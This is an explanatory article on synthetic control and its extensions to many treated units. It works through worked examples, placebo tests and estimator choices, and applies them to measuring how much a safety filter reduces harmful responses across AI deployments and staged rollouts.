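# Synthetic control with many treated units as a way to evaluate safety measures applied across AI deployments

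## What synthetic control estimates, and the problem of a change made to every deployment

Synthetic control is a statistical method for estimating the effect of an intervention on the places that received it. It compares each treated place with a weighted average of untreated places, with the weights fitted so that the average tracks the treated place's outcomes before the intervention. Economists developed the method for regions and countries, and have used it to study terrorism, tobacco taxes, immigration and minimum wages. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied it to a safety measure across many deployments of an AI model. A deployment here means one place where a model is in use and someone records its outcomes, such as a customer's workspace, a product or a country.

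Suppose an operator runs one language model in several hundred deployments, which together make up its fleet. On a single day, the operator turns on a safety filter in every deployment. The filter is a second program that checks each answer and blocks the harmful ones. A change that reaches every deployment in the fleet, at once or in stages, is called a deployment-wide intervention. Over the next month, the rate of harmful responses drops by a third.

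The drop alone doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because other things changed in the same month. When schools close for the summer, a tutoring product loses many of its teenage users, along with any problems they caused. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get a model past its safety training, can spread on a forum for two weeks and then fall out of use. Engineers also rarely ship one change at a time, so the release that carried the filter may have included a new model version or a new classifier for counting harmful responses. A new classifier can change the count even if the responses themselves stay the same. Any of these changes can make the filter look more or less effective than it is.

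In *Using Synthetic Controls*, Abadie (2021) considers a plain before-and-after series an effective tool for studying large short-term effects. Over longer periods, other shocks to the outcome accumulate, and the series no longer separates their effects from the intervention's.

### The outcome that nobody observes

Each deployment i in week t has two potential outcomes: Yᵢₜ(1), the rate of harmful responses with the filter, and Yᵢₜ(0), the rate without it. The filter's effect is the difference, Yᵢₜ(1) − Yᵢₜ(0), but only one of the two outcomes ever happens. For a treated unit (one that receives the intervention) in the post-period (the time after the intervention starts), the operator's logs record Yᵢₜ(1). The task is to estimate the missing outcome, Yᵢₜ(0), which is called the counterfactual. Abadie points out that this requires an assumption about how the outcome would have changed without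 the intervention, but none about how the intervention works.

The usual target is the average effect on the treated, which is the mean of those differences over the units that got the intervention. This average does not necessarily apply to other units. For example, if an operator puts a filter on its most abused products, the average effect there may be far larger than the filter's effect in a spelling checker.

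The notation relies on two assumptions. First, a deployment's outcome depends only on its own treatment. This fails if, for instance, attackers leave filtered deployments for unfiltered ones. Second, the filter has no effect before its start date. If customers heard about the filter in advance and changed their habits, Abadie advises moving the recorded start back to before the announcement. This does not harm the estimate, because the method lets the effect vary from week to week, so the early weeks can show an effect near zero.

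### Fitting the weights

The comparison comes from a donor pool, the set of untreated units. Number the treated unit 1 and the donors 2 to k+1, and let T₀ be the last week of the pre-period, the time before the intervention. Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2021), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, set out the common form of the problem as constrained least squares. Choose the weights wⱼ that minimise

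Σₜ₌₁…T₀ ( Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ )²,  subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1.

We estimate the missing outcome in a later week with the same weighted average, Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ, and the estimated effect is Y₁ₜ minus this average. Analysts often match on other traits too, such as the mix of languages or the share of new accounts, and use a second set of weights to set how much each trait counts in the match.

The two constraints keep the synthetic control inside the convex hull of the donors, which is the range of values that weighted averages of the donors can reach. A treated unit with a higher rate than every donor has no exact match, and the misfit is visible in the pre-period. Ordinary regression would hide the misfit by extrapolating, with negative weights on some donors. The constraints also require outcomes of comparable size, so an analyst should use harmful responses per 10,000 requests rather than raw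 counts.

Synthetic control goes back to *The Economic Costs of Conflict* (Abadie and Gardeazabal, 2003), which estimated what terrorism had cost the Basque Country, one of Spain's richest regions when the violence began. Comparing the region with its own past could not isolate the effect of terrorism, because all of Spain went through a slump when the terrorism was at its worst. The rest of Spain was also a poor comparison, because it was less wealthy, less industrial and less densely populated to start with. Abadie and Gardeazabal therefore used a weighted average of 85 percent Catalonia and 15 percent Madrid, which resembled the Basque Country of the 1960s. Through the 1980s and 1990s, Basque output per head was about 10 percent below that average.

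In the method's best-known application, *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) studied Proposition 99, a 1988 California law that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales were already falling in California and nationally, so, as Cunningham's textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* notes, a further fall after the law did not make clear whether the law had any effect. A weighted blend of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut best matched California's past. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than the blend predicted. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, recomputed the weights with a procedure that is certain to find the best solution and got the same five states, with no weight more than 0.004 from the original.

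### Three answers from one set of numbers

In an invented example of the arithmetic, the operator switches the filter on in only one deployment, at the start of week 4, and uses two others as donors. The figures are harmful responses per 10,000 requests.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated deployment | 12 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| Donor A | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Donor B | 16 | 18 | 17 | 22 |
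| Synthetic control (⅔ A + ⅓ B) | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Weights of two thirds and one third reproduce the treated deployment's first three weeks exactly. The same weights predict 16 for week 4. The deployment recorded 9, so the estimated effect is −7.

A before-and-after comparison gives a smaller figure of −4, since the treated deployment averaged 13 before and had 9 after. Difference-in-differences, the standard tool for such data, subtracts the untreated units' average change from the treated units' average change. With equal weights, the donors' average rose by 3.5, from 14 to 17.5, so the estimate is −4 − 3.5 = −7.5.

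All three methods use the same fall of 4 and differ only in what they assume would have happened without the measure. Something made week 4 worse, when donor A rose by 2 and donor B by 5. The before-and-after comparison assumes that the treated deployment would not have changed. Difference-in-differences assumes a rise of 3.5, halfway between the donors. Synthetic control assumes a rise of 3, because the treated deployment had been more like A than B.

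### Why a match in the past should hold in the future

The justification is a factor model, a model in which shared shocks move all units, each with its own sensitivity to each shock. Abadie and colleagues write the untreated outcome as

Yᵢₜ(0) = δₜ + θₜZᵢ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ.

Here δₜ is a shock that affects every unit equally, Zᵢ represents unit i's measurable traits, and θₜ is the effect of those traits in week t. The term λₜ represents shocks that affect some units more than others, μᵢ is unit i's unobserved sensitivity to them, and εᵢₜ is noise. If the weighted average of the donors matches the treated unit's Z and μ, it responds to each new shock as the treated unit would have without the measure, and the prediction is right on average. Over a long pre-period, a weighted average with the wrong μ would diverge from the treated unit whenever λ changed, so a close fit throughout that period is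 evidence that the μ's match.

The invented numbers follow this model exactly, with no noise and no measured traits. The common shock δ is 10, 12, 11 and 13 over the four weeks. The uneven shock λ, such as the intensity of jailbreak attempts, is 6 in the first three weeks and 9 in the fourth. Donor A has a sensitivity of 0, donor B of 1, and the treated deployment of one third. Without the filter, the treated deployment would have had 13 + 9 × ⅓ = 16 in the fourth week.

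Difference-in-differences is the special case in which λ never changes. Each unit's sensitivity then adds a constant to its rate, which subtraction removes. When λ rises from 6 to 9, subtraction no longer removes all of sensitivity's effect, and using equal weights amounts to assuming that the deployment's sensitivity is one half.

The example has a problem that also matters for real fleets. All three series move in parallel before week 4, so the usual difference-in-differences check of whether earlier trends agree would find nothing wrong. The estimate of −7 depends entirely on matching levels. Some versions of synthetic control, which Cattaneo and colleagues list, let the blend sit a fixed distance above or below the treated unit. Donor A plus 2 then fits the past perfectly and gives an effect of −6, while donor B minus 4 fits equally well and gives −9. Three quiet weeks of data are not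 enough to choose between them. A pre-period that included an earlier wave of attacks could be enough, because A and B would have reacted to it differently.

Abadie and colleagues prove a bound on the bias. When the fit is exact, the bound shrinks as the pre-period grows relative to the scale of the noise. Abadie warns that a long pre-period does not help if the fit is bad, and that a large donor pool with a short history risks over-fitting. With enough donors, some blend will match the treated unit's noise while getting its sensitivities wrong. An operator with thousands of deployments and six weeks of logs faces this risk, and should narrow the pool to donors that resemble the treated deployment before fitting.

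### When the filter goes on everywhere

The example had donors because the operator left two deployments without the filter. Suppose the operator had instead applied it to every deployment, and that it removes 7 harmful responses per 10,000 wherever it runs. In week 4, donor A would then record 6 instead of 13, and donor B would record 15 instead of 22. The blend would be ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 15 = 9. The treated deployment also records 9, so the estimated effect would be zero.

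That result does not depend on the size of the effect. When the donors have the filter too, the calculation returns the treated deployment's effect minus the weighted average of the donors' effects. This difference can show that the filter works better in one deployment than in others, but any effect common to all of them cancels out. More generally, Abadie and colleagues state that such a study is feasible only if some units are exposed and others are not, or if their levels of exposure differ notably.

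To keep their donor pool untreated, they dropped eleven states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or steep tax rises, and they ended the study in 2000 because anti-tobacco measures had spread to many of the remaining states by about then. That spread took roughly a decade, whereas a software operator can change every deployment in an afternoon and leave no untreated ones for comparison.

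### The placebo test

Even with good donors, a gap of −7 might be ordinary prediction error. The placebo test measures how large such errors tend to be. The analyst pretends that a donor received the intervention, builds a synthetic control for it from all the other units, and records the gap. The analyst repeats this for every donor, then ranks the real gap among the placebo gaps.

Raw gaps can mislead, because some units are hard to match at any time. In the invented example, donor B has the highest rate of the three, so no average of the others can reach it. The closest match is the treated deployment alone, which misses B by 4 in each of the early weeks and by 13 in week 4. Donor A has the lowest rate, so it is also hard to match, but the misses are smaller, at 2 in the early weeks and 4 in week 4. Ranked by raw gap, B's 13 comes ahead of the treated deployment's 7. Abadie and colleagues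 therefore propose dividing each unit's typical error after the intervention by its typical error before. That ratio is 2 for A and 3.25 for B. The treated deployment ranks first because it had no error before the intervention, which makes its ratio effectively infinite.

The p-value is the share of units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's. Because the treated unit always counts toward this share, the smallest possible p-value with k donors is 1/(k+1). In the example, that minimum is one third, however large the effect. A p-value of 5 percent requires at least 19 donors, and 1 percent requires at least 99. California had the largest ratio and 38 donors, so its p-value was 1/39, or about 0.026.

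Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, show that the test has no power if the significance threshold is below this floor. It could not detect the effect of even a filter that eliminated all harm. They propose a variant that leaves out two units at a time, so the number of reference values grows with the square of the number of units. In simulations with 30 American states and a threshold of 2 percent, where the ordinary test has no power, the variant detected large effects and kept false alarms below 2 percent. Its guarantee is weaker, because the limit on the false-alarm rate can hold on average over many data sets without holding for each one.

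Adding donors does not fix the other weakness, which is that the p-value is exact only if every unit was equally likely to be the treated one. Operators seldom choose deployments at random, and they tend to start where the problems are worst. Lei and Sudijono tested how sensitive the California result is to unequal chances of treatment under their variant. They found that the p-value stays below 5 percent until the states' chances may differ from equal by a factor of about 1.4. That margin looks narrow for an operator that applies its filter to the most abused deployments first.

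### What counts as a unit

A state is an obvious unit for studying a state law, but a fleet of AI deployments can be divided into units in several ways. The choice of unit affects both what the estimate means and how precise it can be.

| Unit | What the choice changes |
|---|---|
| Request | Almost unlimited in number, but each one happens once and has no past to match. The analyst has to group requests before the method can start. |
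| User | Has a history, though for most people it is a row of zeros. One person may also hold several accounts, some with the filter and some without. |
| Workspace | Often has enough traffic for a steady rate, and an operator can switch a filter on for one and not another. Sizes vary enormously. |
| Country | Gives a smooth series and a natural boundary for legal rules. There are few of them, with different languages, laws and products. |
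| Model | Captures changes made by retraining. An operator runs only a handful, and replaces them before a long pre-period can build up. |

Larger units have less noisy rates. At 13 harmful responses per 10,000 requests, a workspace with 1,000 requests a week would average 1.3 harmful responses a week, and chance alone would move its weekly rate by about 11 per 10,000 (one standard deviation), more than the whole effect in the example. With a million requests a week, the standard deviation is about 0.4 per 10,000, provided the model's errors are independent from one request to the next, which is doubtful for copies of one model. But using larger units leaves fewer of them, which raises the lowest p-value the analyst can get. An operator active in twelve countries that tries a filter in one of them cannot get a p-value below 1/12 with the ordinary placebo test.

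The choice of unit also determines whose average the study reports. Unless the analyst weights by traffic, a mean over workspaces counts a two-person firm as much as a bank, so a filter that works well only in small workspaces could look like a success even if most users saw no change. In a 2021 lecture, *Synthetic Controls*, Abadie remarks that interventions on small units may be infeasible for reasons of fairness, or ineffective because the units affect one another. Both problems apply when an operator protects one user from harmful answers but not a colleague.

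An operator that wants to change its whole fleet and still measure the effect has several options. It can roll the filter out in waves and use the deployments still waiting as donors, with estimators built for many treated units. Some analysts would use other companies' systems for comparison, and others would withhold the filter from a small random group of deployments. Still others would use no untreated deployments and compare the same system with itself. The case for each option depends on whether any deployment without the filter is a fair comparison for one that has it, and on whether a thousand copies of one model count as a thousand observations or closer to one.

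## How the method is extended to many treated units

Suppose the operator turns the filter on in 300 deployments on the same day and leaves 100 without it. The analyst must then estimate 300 missing series instead of one. Economists have worked at this scale for some years. Shen, Song and Abadie (2025), in *Efficiently Learning Synthetic Control Models for High-dimensional Disaggregated Data*, list studies that compared 24 hospitals with 132 untreated ones, 66 city blocks with 3,535, and 43 American states with only 7.

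The case for extending synthetic control in this way is that the task stays the same however many units are treated. Moev (2025), in *Correlated Synthetic Controls*, arranges the outcomes in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each period, and divides it into four blocks. For the filter, the blocks look like this:

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 donors | Rate without the filter: recorded | Rate without the filter: recorded |
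| 300 treated deployments | Rate without the filter: recorded | Rate without the filter: missing |

To estimate the effect, the analyst fills in the missing block, whether it has one row or 300. Any method that predicts missing values well is a candidate, and the analyst can test it by hiding some recorded values and predicting them.

The donors' histories are also the same for every treated unit. Shen and colleagues use this to write all the fits as a single regression,

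Y = XΘ + E.

The joint model is Y = XΘ + E, where each column of Y is one treated unit's pre-period, X contains the donors' pre-periods, each column of Θ contains one treated unit's weights, and E is the error. If there are more weeks than donors and the analyst drops the two constraints on the weights, the same matrix inversion can be used for every treated unit. By Shen and colleagues' operation counts, a joint fit for 500 treated units, 50 donors and 100 weeks takes roughly 65 times fewer steps than 500 separate fits. When donors outnumber weeks, Shen and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They used this version to study how stay-at-home orders during the COVID-19 pandemic affected unemployment in American counties.

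Many treated units also add information about the weights. If 300 deployments all resemble the same blend of donors, each one is another noisy measurement of that blend, and averaging them removes most of the noise on the treated side but not the noise in the donors. If the weights are given and are the same for every treated unit, and each unit has independent noise with variance σ², the noise in one week's average effect has variance σ²(1/n₁ + Σⱼwⱼ²), where n₁ is the number of treated units. With weights of one half on each of two donors, Σⱼwⱼ² is 0.5 regardless of the number of treated units.

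### One set of weights or hundreds

The analyst can build a separate synthetic control for each treated deployment or use one set of weights for all of them. Separate weights give each deployment its own estimated effect, so the operator can see whether the filter works in tutoring products but not in coding assistants. But with 300 deployments and 100 donors, the analyst must fit 30,000 weights to a few weeks of data. Shared weights reduce that number to 100, but every deployment then gets the same comparison. Moev gives the example of a very low-wage worker who has the same synthetic control as a very high-wage worker.

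Using shared weights is equivalent to building one synthetic control for the treated units' average. If Bₜ is the blend's value in week t and Ȳₜ is the treated average, then

Σᵢ (Yᵢₜ − Bₜ)² = n₁(Ȳₜ − Bₜ)² + Σᵢ (Yᵢₜ − Ȳₜ)²,

and the last term does not depend on the weights. Moev counts every treated unit in every period as an observation for the shared fit. By this identity, only the average for each period affects the weights. Six weeks of logs therefore give six numbers to fit, however many deployments lie behind them, though the numbers are less noisy when there are more.

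Averaging has another problem, which Shen and colleagues call interpolation bias. Suppose that half the treated deployments are children's tutors with very low rates of harmful responses, and half are adult fiction apps with high rates. Their average rate may be close to that of a customer service bot. If customer service bots react to a new jailbreak differently from both groups, a comparison based on them will be wrong even though it matched the past data.

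### Two perfect fits that disagree

Separate weights avoid that mixture, but they often have no unique solution. Moev shows this with made-up city populations. The setting is the division of Germany after the Second World War, which cut West German cities near the new border off from nearby markets. City H is near the border, and A, B and C are possible donors. Moev gives values for 1922 and 1937. Suppose that the 1952 populations were then as follows:

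| | 1922 | 1937 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City H | 420 | 480 | 520 |
| City A | 400 | 450 | 500 |
| City B | 440 | 510 | 570 |
| City C | 500 | 600 | 750 |
| 0.5 A + 0.5 B | 420 | 480 | 535 |
| 0.8 A + 0.2 C | 420 | 480 | 550 |

Both blends match H exactly in both earlier years. In 1952, the blend of A and B gives an effect of −15, and the blend of A and C gives −30. Any mixture of the two blends fits just as well, so the data are consistent with every estimate in between.

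In this example, three donors are enough to cause the problem because they lie on a straight line, with every extra 20 in 1922 matched by an extra 30 in 1937. With more donors, the problem can occur without this coincidence. The weights have to match one value for each period and sum to one, so once the donors outnumber the periods by more than one, a unit well inside their convex hull has infinitely many exact fits. An operator with 100 donors and six weeks of logs has this problem for most of its deployments.

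Abadie and L’Hour (2021), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, choose among the fits by adding a penalty for using donors that are unlike the treated unit. Their estimator can match on other traits as well. Zhang (2019), in *Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Multiple Treated Units*, writes the version that uses pre-period outcomes alone. For each treated unit i, the analyst chooses the weights that minimise

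Σₜ (Yᵢₜ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼYⱼₜ)² + γ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Σₜ (Yᵢₜ − Yⱼₜ)²,

again with weights that are not negative and sum to one. The first term measures how far the blend is from the treated unit. The second measures how far the individual donors are from it, and γ sets how much that counts.

City A differs from H by 20 in 1922 and 30 in 1937, so its squared distance is 20² + 30² = 1,300. City B is equally far from H in the opposite direction. City C's squared distance is 80² + 120² = 20,800. Leaving out γ, the penalty for the blend of A and B is 0.5 × 1,300 + 0.5 × 1,300 = 1,300. For the blend of A and C, it is 0.8 × 1,300 + 0.2 × 20,800 = 5,200. The method selects the blend of A and B for any positive γ, because that blend has no misfit and no other blend of these donors has a lower penalty. The resulting estimate is −15.

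In most data the two terms conflict. A very small γ only breaks ties among the best fits, while a very large one puts all the weight on the closest donor. Zhang sets γ by fitting the weights to one part of the pre-period and checking how well they predict the rest. The penalty makes the answer unique, but the only reason to find that answer more credible is that the penalty should reduce interpolation bias, since a city of similar size is more likely to have similar prospects.

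Abadie and L’Hour tested the estimator on data from the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American employment programme for disadvantaged workers. The data covered 185 treated people and 260 controls, and the outcome was earnings in 1978. A fleet study would have a similar number of units, although deployment logs usually cover many more periods than annual earnings records.

### Partial pooling

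Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Staggered Adoption*, fit separate weights for every treated unit but also check how well the average fits. They show that the error in the average effect depends on both the misfit of each treated unit and the misfit of their average. Their weights minimise a combination of the two,

ν × (misfit of the average) + (1 − ν) × (misfit of the separate units),

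with ν between 0 and 1. Setting ν = 0 gives ordinary separate synthetic controls, whose estimated effects the analyst then averages. Setting ν = 1 fits only the average.

The best value of ν depends on whether the units start treatment together. Suppose one deployment's synthetic control is too sensitive to the intensity of jailbreak attempts by 0.2, and another's is not sensitive enough by 0.2. If both deployments get the filter in the same week, when the intensity is 3 above its earlier level, the predictions are wrong by +0.6 and −0.6, and the errors cancel in the average. If the second deployment gets the filter later, when the intensity is only 1 above its earlier level, the errors are +0.6 and −0.2, and the average error is 0.2. The separate fits therefore matter in a staged rollout, even to an operator interested only in the average.

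*Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory. When all units adopt a policy at once, the error bound no longer depends on the separate fits, which supports setting ν = 1, as do the paper's simulation results. An operator who treats 300 deployments on one day and wants a single average therefore needs only a synthetic control for the average of the 300.

### Weights that depend on a deployment's traits

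Moev's correlated synthetic controls are a different compromise, in which treated units with the same traits share the same weights. The weight on donor j in the comparison for treated unit i is

wᵢⱼ = ωⱼ + Σₖ xᵢₖαⱼₖ.

Here ωⱼ is the part common to all treated units, xᵢₖ is unit i's value for trait k, and αⱼₖ is the amount by which that trait changes the weight on donor j. The analyst chooses ω, α and an intercept ηᵢ for each treated unit to minimise

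Σᵢ Σₜ (Yᵢₜ − ηᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼYⱼₜ)²

over the pre-period, while keeping every treated unit's weights non-negative with a sum of one. In a fleet, the traits might be industry and main language. Two coding assistants in English would have identical weights. A tutoring product in English would have partly different ones, because it shares the language but not the industry.

Moev allows only discrete traits that stay fixed over time. The reason given is that the weights must sum to one for every treated unit, which requires

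Σⱼ ωⱼ + Σₖ xᵢₖ Σⱼ αⱼₖ = 1

at every value of xᵢₖ that occurs. Moev takes this to be impossible in general for a continuous trait and suggests sorting such a trait into bands, as one might group deployments by weekly traffic. The constraint is actually less strict. If the common parts sum to one and each trait's coefficients sum to zero across the donors, the total is one at any value of x. What limits a continuous trait is the need to keep each weight non-negative from the smallest deployment to the largest.

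Sharing weights can still leave multiple solutions. Moev argues that it cannot, because no single blend can exactly match two units that have the same traits but different histories, but several blends can be equally good without being exact. For example, suppose city H is replaced with two treated cities of the same type, one with populations of 410 and 500 and the other with 430 and 460. No blend of A, B and C matches either city, but their average is 420 and 480, the same as H. The identity for shared weights implies that the best blends are those that match the average, so A with B and A with C are tied again. The intercepts do not break the tie. An operator with more donors than weeks would still need a penalty like Abadie and L'Hour's, applied to the average of each group.

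### Why difference-in-differences can be biased

Most economists would use difference-in-differences when there are many treated units. The earlier example showed that uneven shocks can bias this method, and four group means are enough to show the size of the bias.

This version of the factor model leaves out the measured traits and assumes that the noise averages to zero. δ₀ and λ₀ are the average values of the even and uneven shocks before the intervention, and δ₁ and λ₁ are their values after it. The treated units' average sensitivity to the uneven shock is m, the donors' is d, and the true effect is τ.

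| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated units | δ₀ + λ₀m | δ₁ + λ₁m + τ |
| Donors | δ₀ + λ₀d | δ₁ + λ₁d |

The treated units change by (δ₁ − δ₀) + (λ₁ − λ₀)m + τ, and the donors change by (δ₁ − δ₀) + (λ₁ − λ₀)d. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves

τ + (λ₁ − λ₀)(m − d).

The bias is the change in the shock times the gap in average sensitivity. In the earlier example with one treated deployment, this is 3 × (⅓ − ½) = −0.5, which is why difference-in-differences gave −7.5 instead of −7. If an operator puts the filter first on the deployments that attackers target most, m is greater than d. A new wave of attacks will then make the filter look less effective than it is.

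Moev prints the same bias divided by n₀, the number of donors. The extra factor comes from an algebraic slip in the paper's appendix, where the proof drops an n₀ from the numerator but keeps the one in the denominator. Adding donors of the same kind does not change the bias, because their average sensitivity stays the same, whereas the printed formula implies that an operator could remove almost all of the bias this way.

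### How correlated weights performed

Moev uses simulations to compare correlated weights with difference-in-differences and Abadie and L’Hour's penalised estimator. Each simulated data set follows a factor model. The main setting has three uneven shocks and 100 units, about 15 of them treated, observed over six periods. Units with certain sensitivities are more likely to receive treatment, and the true effect is 1. The table gives the average error over 1,000 data sets.

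| Setting | Correlated weights | Penalised weights | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.94 |
| 200 units instead of 100 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| Treatment at random | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Four periods | 2.43 | 4.71 | 3.53 |
| Eight periods | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

In the main setting, difference-in-differences misses nearly the whole effect. Doubling the number of units does not help, which is consistent with the formula that does not divide by n₀. When treatment is assigned at random, the two groups have the same average sensitivity apart from chance, so the bias disappears.

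The shocks that Moev lists explain the large errors with four periods. The third shock averages about 2.2 in the first three periods and jumps to 5.4 in the fourth. The units most sensitive to it were also the most likely to be treated, so their outcomes rose for reasons unrelated to the treatment. None of the three estimators could correct for this from so few earlier periods, in which the shock was much smaller. An operator that launches a filter just before an unusual wave of attacks would face the same problem.

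These results are weaker evidence for correlated weights than the averages suggest. Moev drew the shocks once and reused them in all 1,000 data sets, so the ranking may partly reflect that one draw. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in an average. The root-mean-square error, in which they do not cancel, was 1.91 for correlated weights, 2.40 for difference-in-differences and 2.68 for penalised weights. All three are larger than the effect. With eight periods, correlated weights and difference-in-differences had almost the same error, at 1.42 and 1.40. Moev also proves a bound on the error of correlated weights, but it holds only if the fit is exact and the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every unit.

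Moev then applied the estimator to the Mariel Boatlift of 1980, when almost 125,000 Cubans left for the United States and increased Miami's labour supply by about 8 percent. Economists disagree about its effect on local wages. David Card found no effect in 1990, George Borjas found a fall in 2017, and Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov found no effect in 2018. Moev used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that follows the same households over time, and built a synthetic control for each of 42 male workers. The public data identify only the state, so the treated group is workers in Florida rather than Miami.

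Before estimating the effect, Moev fitted both synthetic control estimators to between one and four years of earlier data and used them to predict hours worked and wages in 1978 and 1979. Correlated weights had the smaller error in five of the eight comparisons. With four years of history, their error for hours was 581 hours a year, against 668 for penalised weights, but their error for wages was larger, at 0.75 against 0.67 on a log scale.

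The final estimates show lower wages for the 25 workers without a college degree and no clear effect for the 17 with one. The weights behind the wage result were fitted to a single year, so the intercept in Moev's formula can reproduce each worker's wage exactly whatever the weights are, and the data do little to determine them. The confidence intervals also do not account for uncertainty about the weights. The application shows how to estimate separate effects for different groups, which an operator would want for different kinds of product, but it does not settle the dispute over the boatlift.

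### Methods that model the whole table

Generalised synthetic control, which Yiqing Xu proposed in 2017, estimates the factor model itself. The analyst first uses the donors to estimate the shared shocks in every week, then uses the treated units' pre-period outcomes to estimate how sensitive each unit is to those shocks. Multiplying the shocks by these sensitivities gives the missing outcomes. Because the method doesn't rely on positive donor weights, it can extrapolate to a deployment whose rate is higher than every donor's, but this is safe only if the model is right. Like synthetic control, it needs a pre-period in which the shocks varied. Moev prefers synthetic control partly because real data may not follow a factor model, and each week's outcomes may instead depend directly on those of the week before.

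Matrix completion, as Susan Athey and colleagues apply it to such data, treats the missing outcomes as gaps in a table. The analyst looks for a complete table L that stays close to the recorded untreated outcomes and that a few underlying patterns can describe. In its basic form, L minimises

Σ (Yᵢₜ − Lᵢₜ)² + κ‖L‖*,

where the sum covers only the untreated cells. The term ‖L‖*, known as the nuclear norm, is small when a few patterns account for most of the table, and κ sets how much simplicity counts. The gaps can have any shape, so a deployment that gets the filter in week 20 still contributes 19 weeks of untreated data. Moev considers the method better suited to units that start treatment at different times. When they all start together, synthetic control concentrates on the one block that the analyst needs.

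Synthetic difference-in-differences weights both the donors and the weeks. In *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2020) first choose donor weights that make the donors' weighted average run parallel to the treated units' average, whatever the gap between them. A penalty on the squared weights spreads them over more donors and guarantees a unique solution. They then weight the pre-period weeks so that the weighted average of those weeks predicts the donors' post-period outcomes, up to a constant. If the weeks after launch resemble an earlier wave of jailbreaks, the weeks of that wave get the most weight. Finally, they run an ordinary difference-in-differences calculation with both sets of weights.

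Arkhangelsky and colleagues applied three of these estimators to the California tobacco law. Averaged over the 12 years after the law, the estimated change in annual cigarette sales per person was −27.4 packs with difference-in-differences (standard error 16.4), −19.8 with synthetic control (7.7) and −13.4 with synthetic difference-in-differences (7.6). They consider the last estimate more credible, but nobody knows the true effect, and the choice of estimator alone changed the estimate by a factor of two.

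### Placebo tests with many treated units

The placebo test also changes when there are many treated units. The analyst draws random groups of the same size as the treated group and compares their average gaps with the treated group's. This makes much smaller p-values possible. With 3 treated units and 17 donors, there are 1,140 possible groups of three among the 20 units, so the smallest possible p-value is below 0.001, compared with 1/18 for one treated unit and 17 donors.

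However, the random groups will often include units that received the intervention. If half the fleet has the filter, about half of each placebo group will have it too. Zhang argues that this distorts the reference distribution and makes real effects harder to detect. Zhang tested an alternative that compares the treated units' prediction errors after the intervention with their errors before it, refitting the weights with each earlier period left out in turn. In simulations, this test kept false alarms near 5 percent. It detected effects more often than the placebo test when there were enough periods relative to units, but had no clear advantage when units outnumbered periods. A fleet with hundreds of deployments and six weeks of logs is in the less favourable position, since the test would have only six earlier errors to compare with.

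### Choosing an estimator for a rollout

The right estimator depends on how the operator chose the treated deployments, when each deployment got the filter, and whether one average effect is enough.

| Rollout | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A random subset gets the filter on one day | Difference-in-differences | Treated deployments and donors have the same average sensitivity, apart from chance. |
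| A chosen subset gets it on one day, and the operator wants the average effect | One synthetic control for the treated average, or synthetic difference-in-differences if the levels don't match | Errors in the separate fits can cancel when all the start dates are the same. |
| A chosen subset gets it on one day, and the operator wants the effect in each deployment | Penalised separate weights | The penalty avoids arbitrary choices among equally good fits. |
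| As above, but with noisy histories and good records of each deployment's industry and language | Correlated weights with an added penalty | Similar deployments can share information. |
| Histories are long and include several shocks, and some treated deployments are outside the donors' range | Generalised synthetic control | It can extrapolate, and the past shocks reveal each deployment's sensitivity. |
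| Deployments get the filter in waves | Partially pooled weights or matrix completion | Both allow for different start dates. |

The analyst can compare two plausible estimators before looking at any post-launch data by hiding the last few weeks of the pre-period and checking which estimator predicts those weeks better. Moev's comparison on the Florida workers was this kind of check. The hidden weeks should include a shock that affected some deployments more than others.

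## The case for using later waves of a rollout as donors

An operator that turns on a filter everywhere at once has no donors left, but many operators release changes in stages. They start with a small share of customers, watch for problems, and then extend the change in waves. Engineers call this a phased release or staged rollout, and *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes it as widely used in the technology industry. Apple's App Store, for example, can spread an app update over seven days. Until the last wave, some deployments have the change and others do not yet have it.

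Deployments still waiting for the measure are probably the closest donors an operator can find. They run the same model behind the same interface as the treated deployments, and the same classifier counts their harmful responses. If the operator replaces that classifier in week 22, the counts change in both groups, and the comparison can remove the change. If a new jailbreak spreads, both groups face it in the same week. In the factor model, treated deployments and donors share shocks, so the weights only need to match each deployment's sensitivity to them. A rival company's chatbot has its own release dates and definition of a harmful response, so its rate of harmful responses also changes for reasons that no weighting can match.

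Deployments waiting for the filter also have an advantage over those that will never get it. An operator that exempts a deployment usually has a reason, such as the public having no access to it, and that reason often makes the deployment a poor comparison. The operator does intend to protect a deployment in wave 3. Using it as a donor leaves its users no worse off, because the operator had already decided to stage the rollout.

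With several waves, the operator can also repeat the comparison, first comparing wave 1 with the later waves, then wave 2 with those still waiting, and so on. A coincidence that distorts one launch, such as a marketing campaign aimed at wave 1 customers, is unlikely to recur at all the others.

Ben-Michael and colleagues define the donors for unit j, k periods after it starts treatment, as all the units still untreated at that point. These are the units with Tᵢ > Tⱼ + k, where Tᵢ is the period in which unit i starts treatment. They studied laws requiring American school districts to bargain with teachers' unions, which 33 states passed between 1964 and 1987. Each state's donors were the states that still had no such law ten years after it passed one. They found no effect on teachers' salaries or school spending, contrary to an influential study from 1996.

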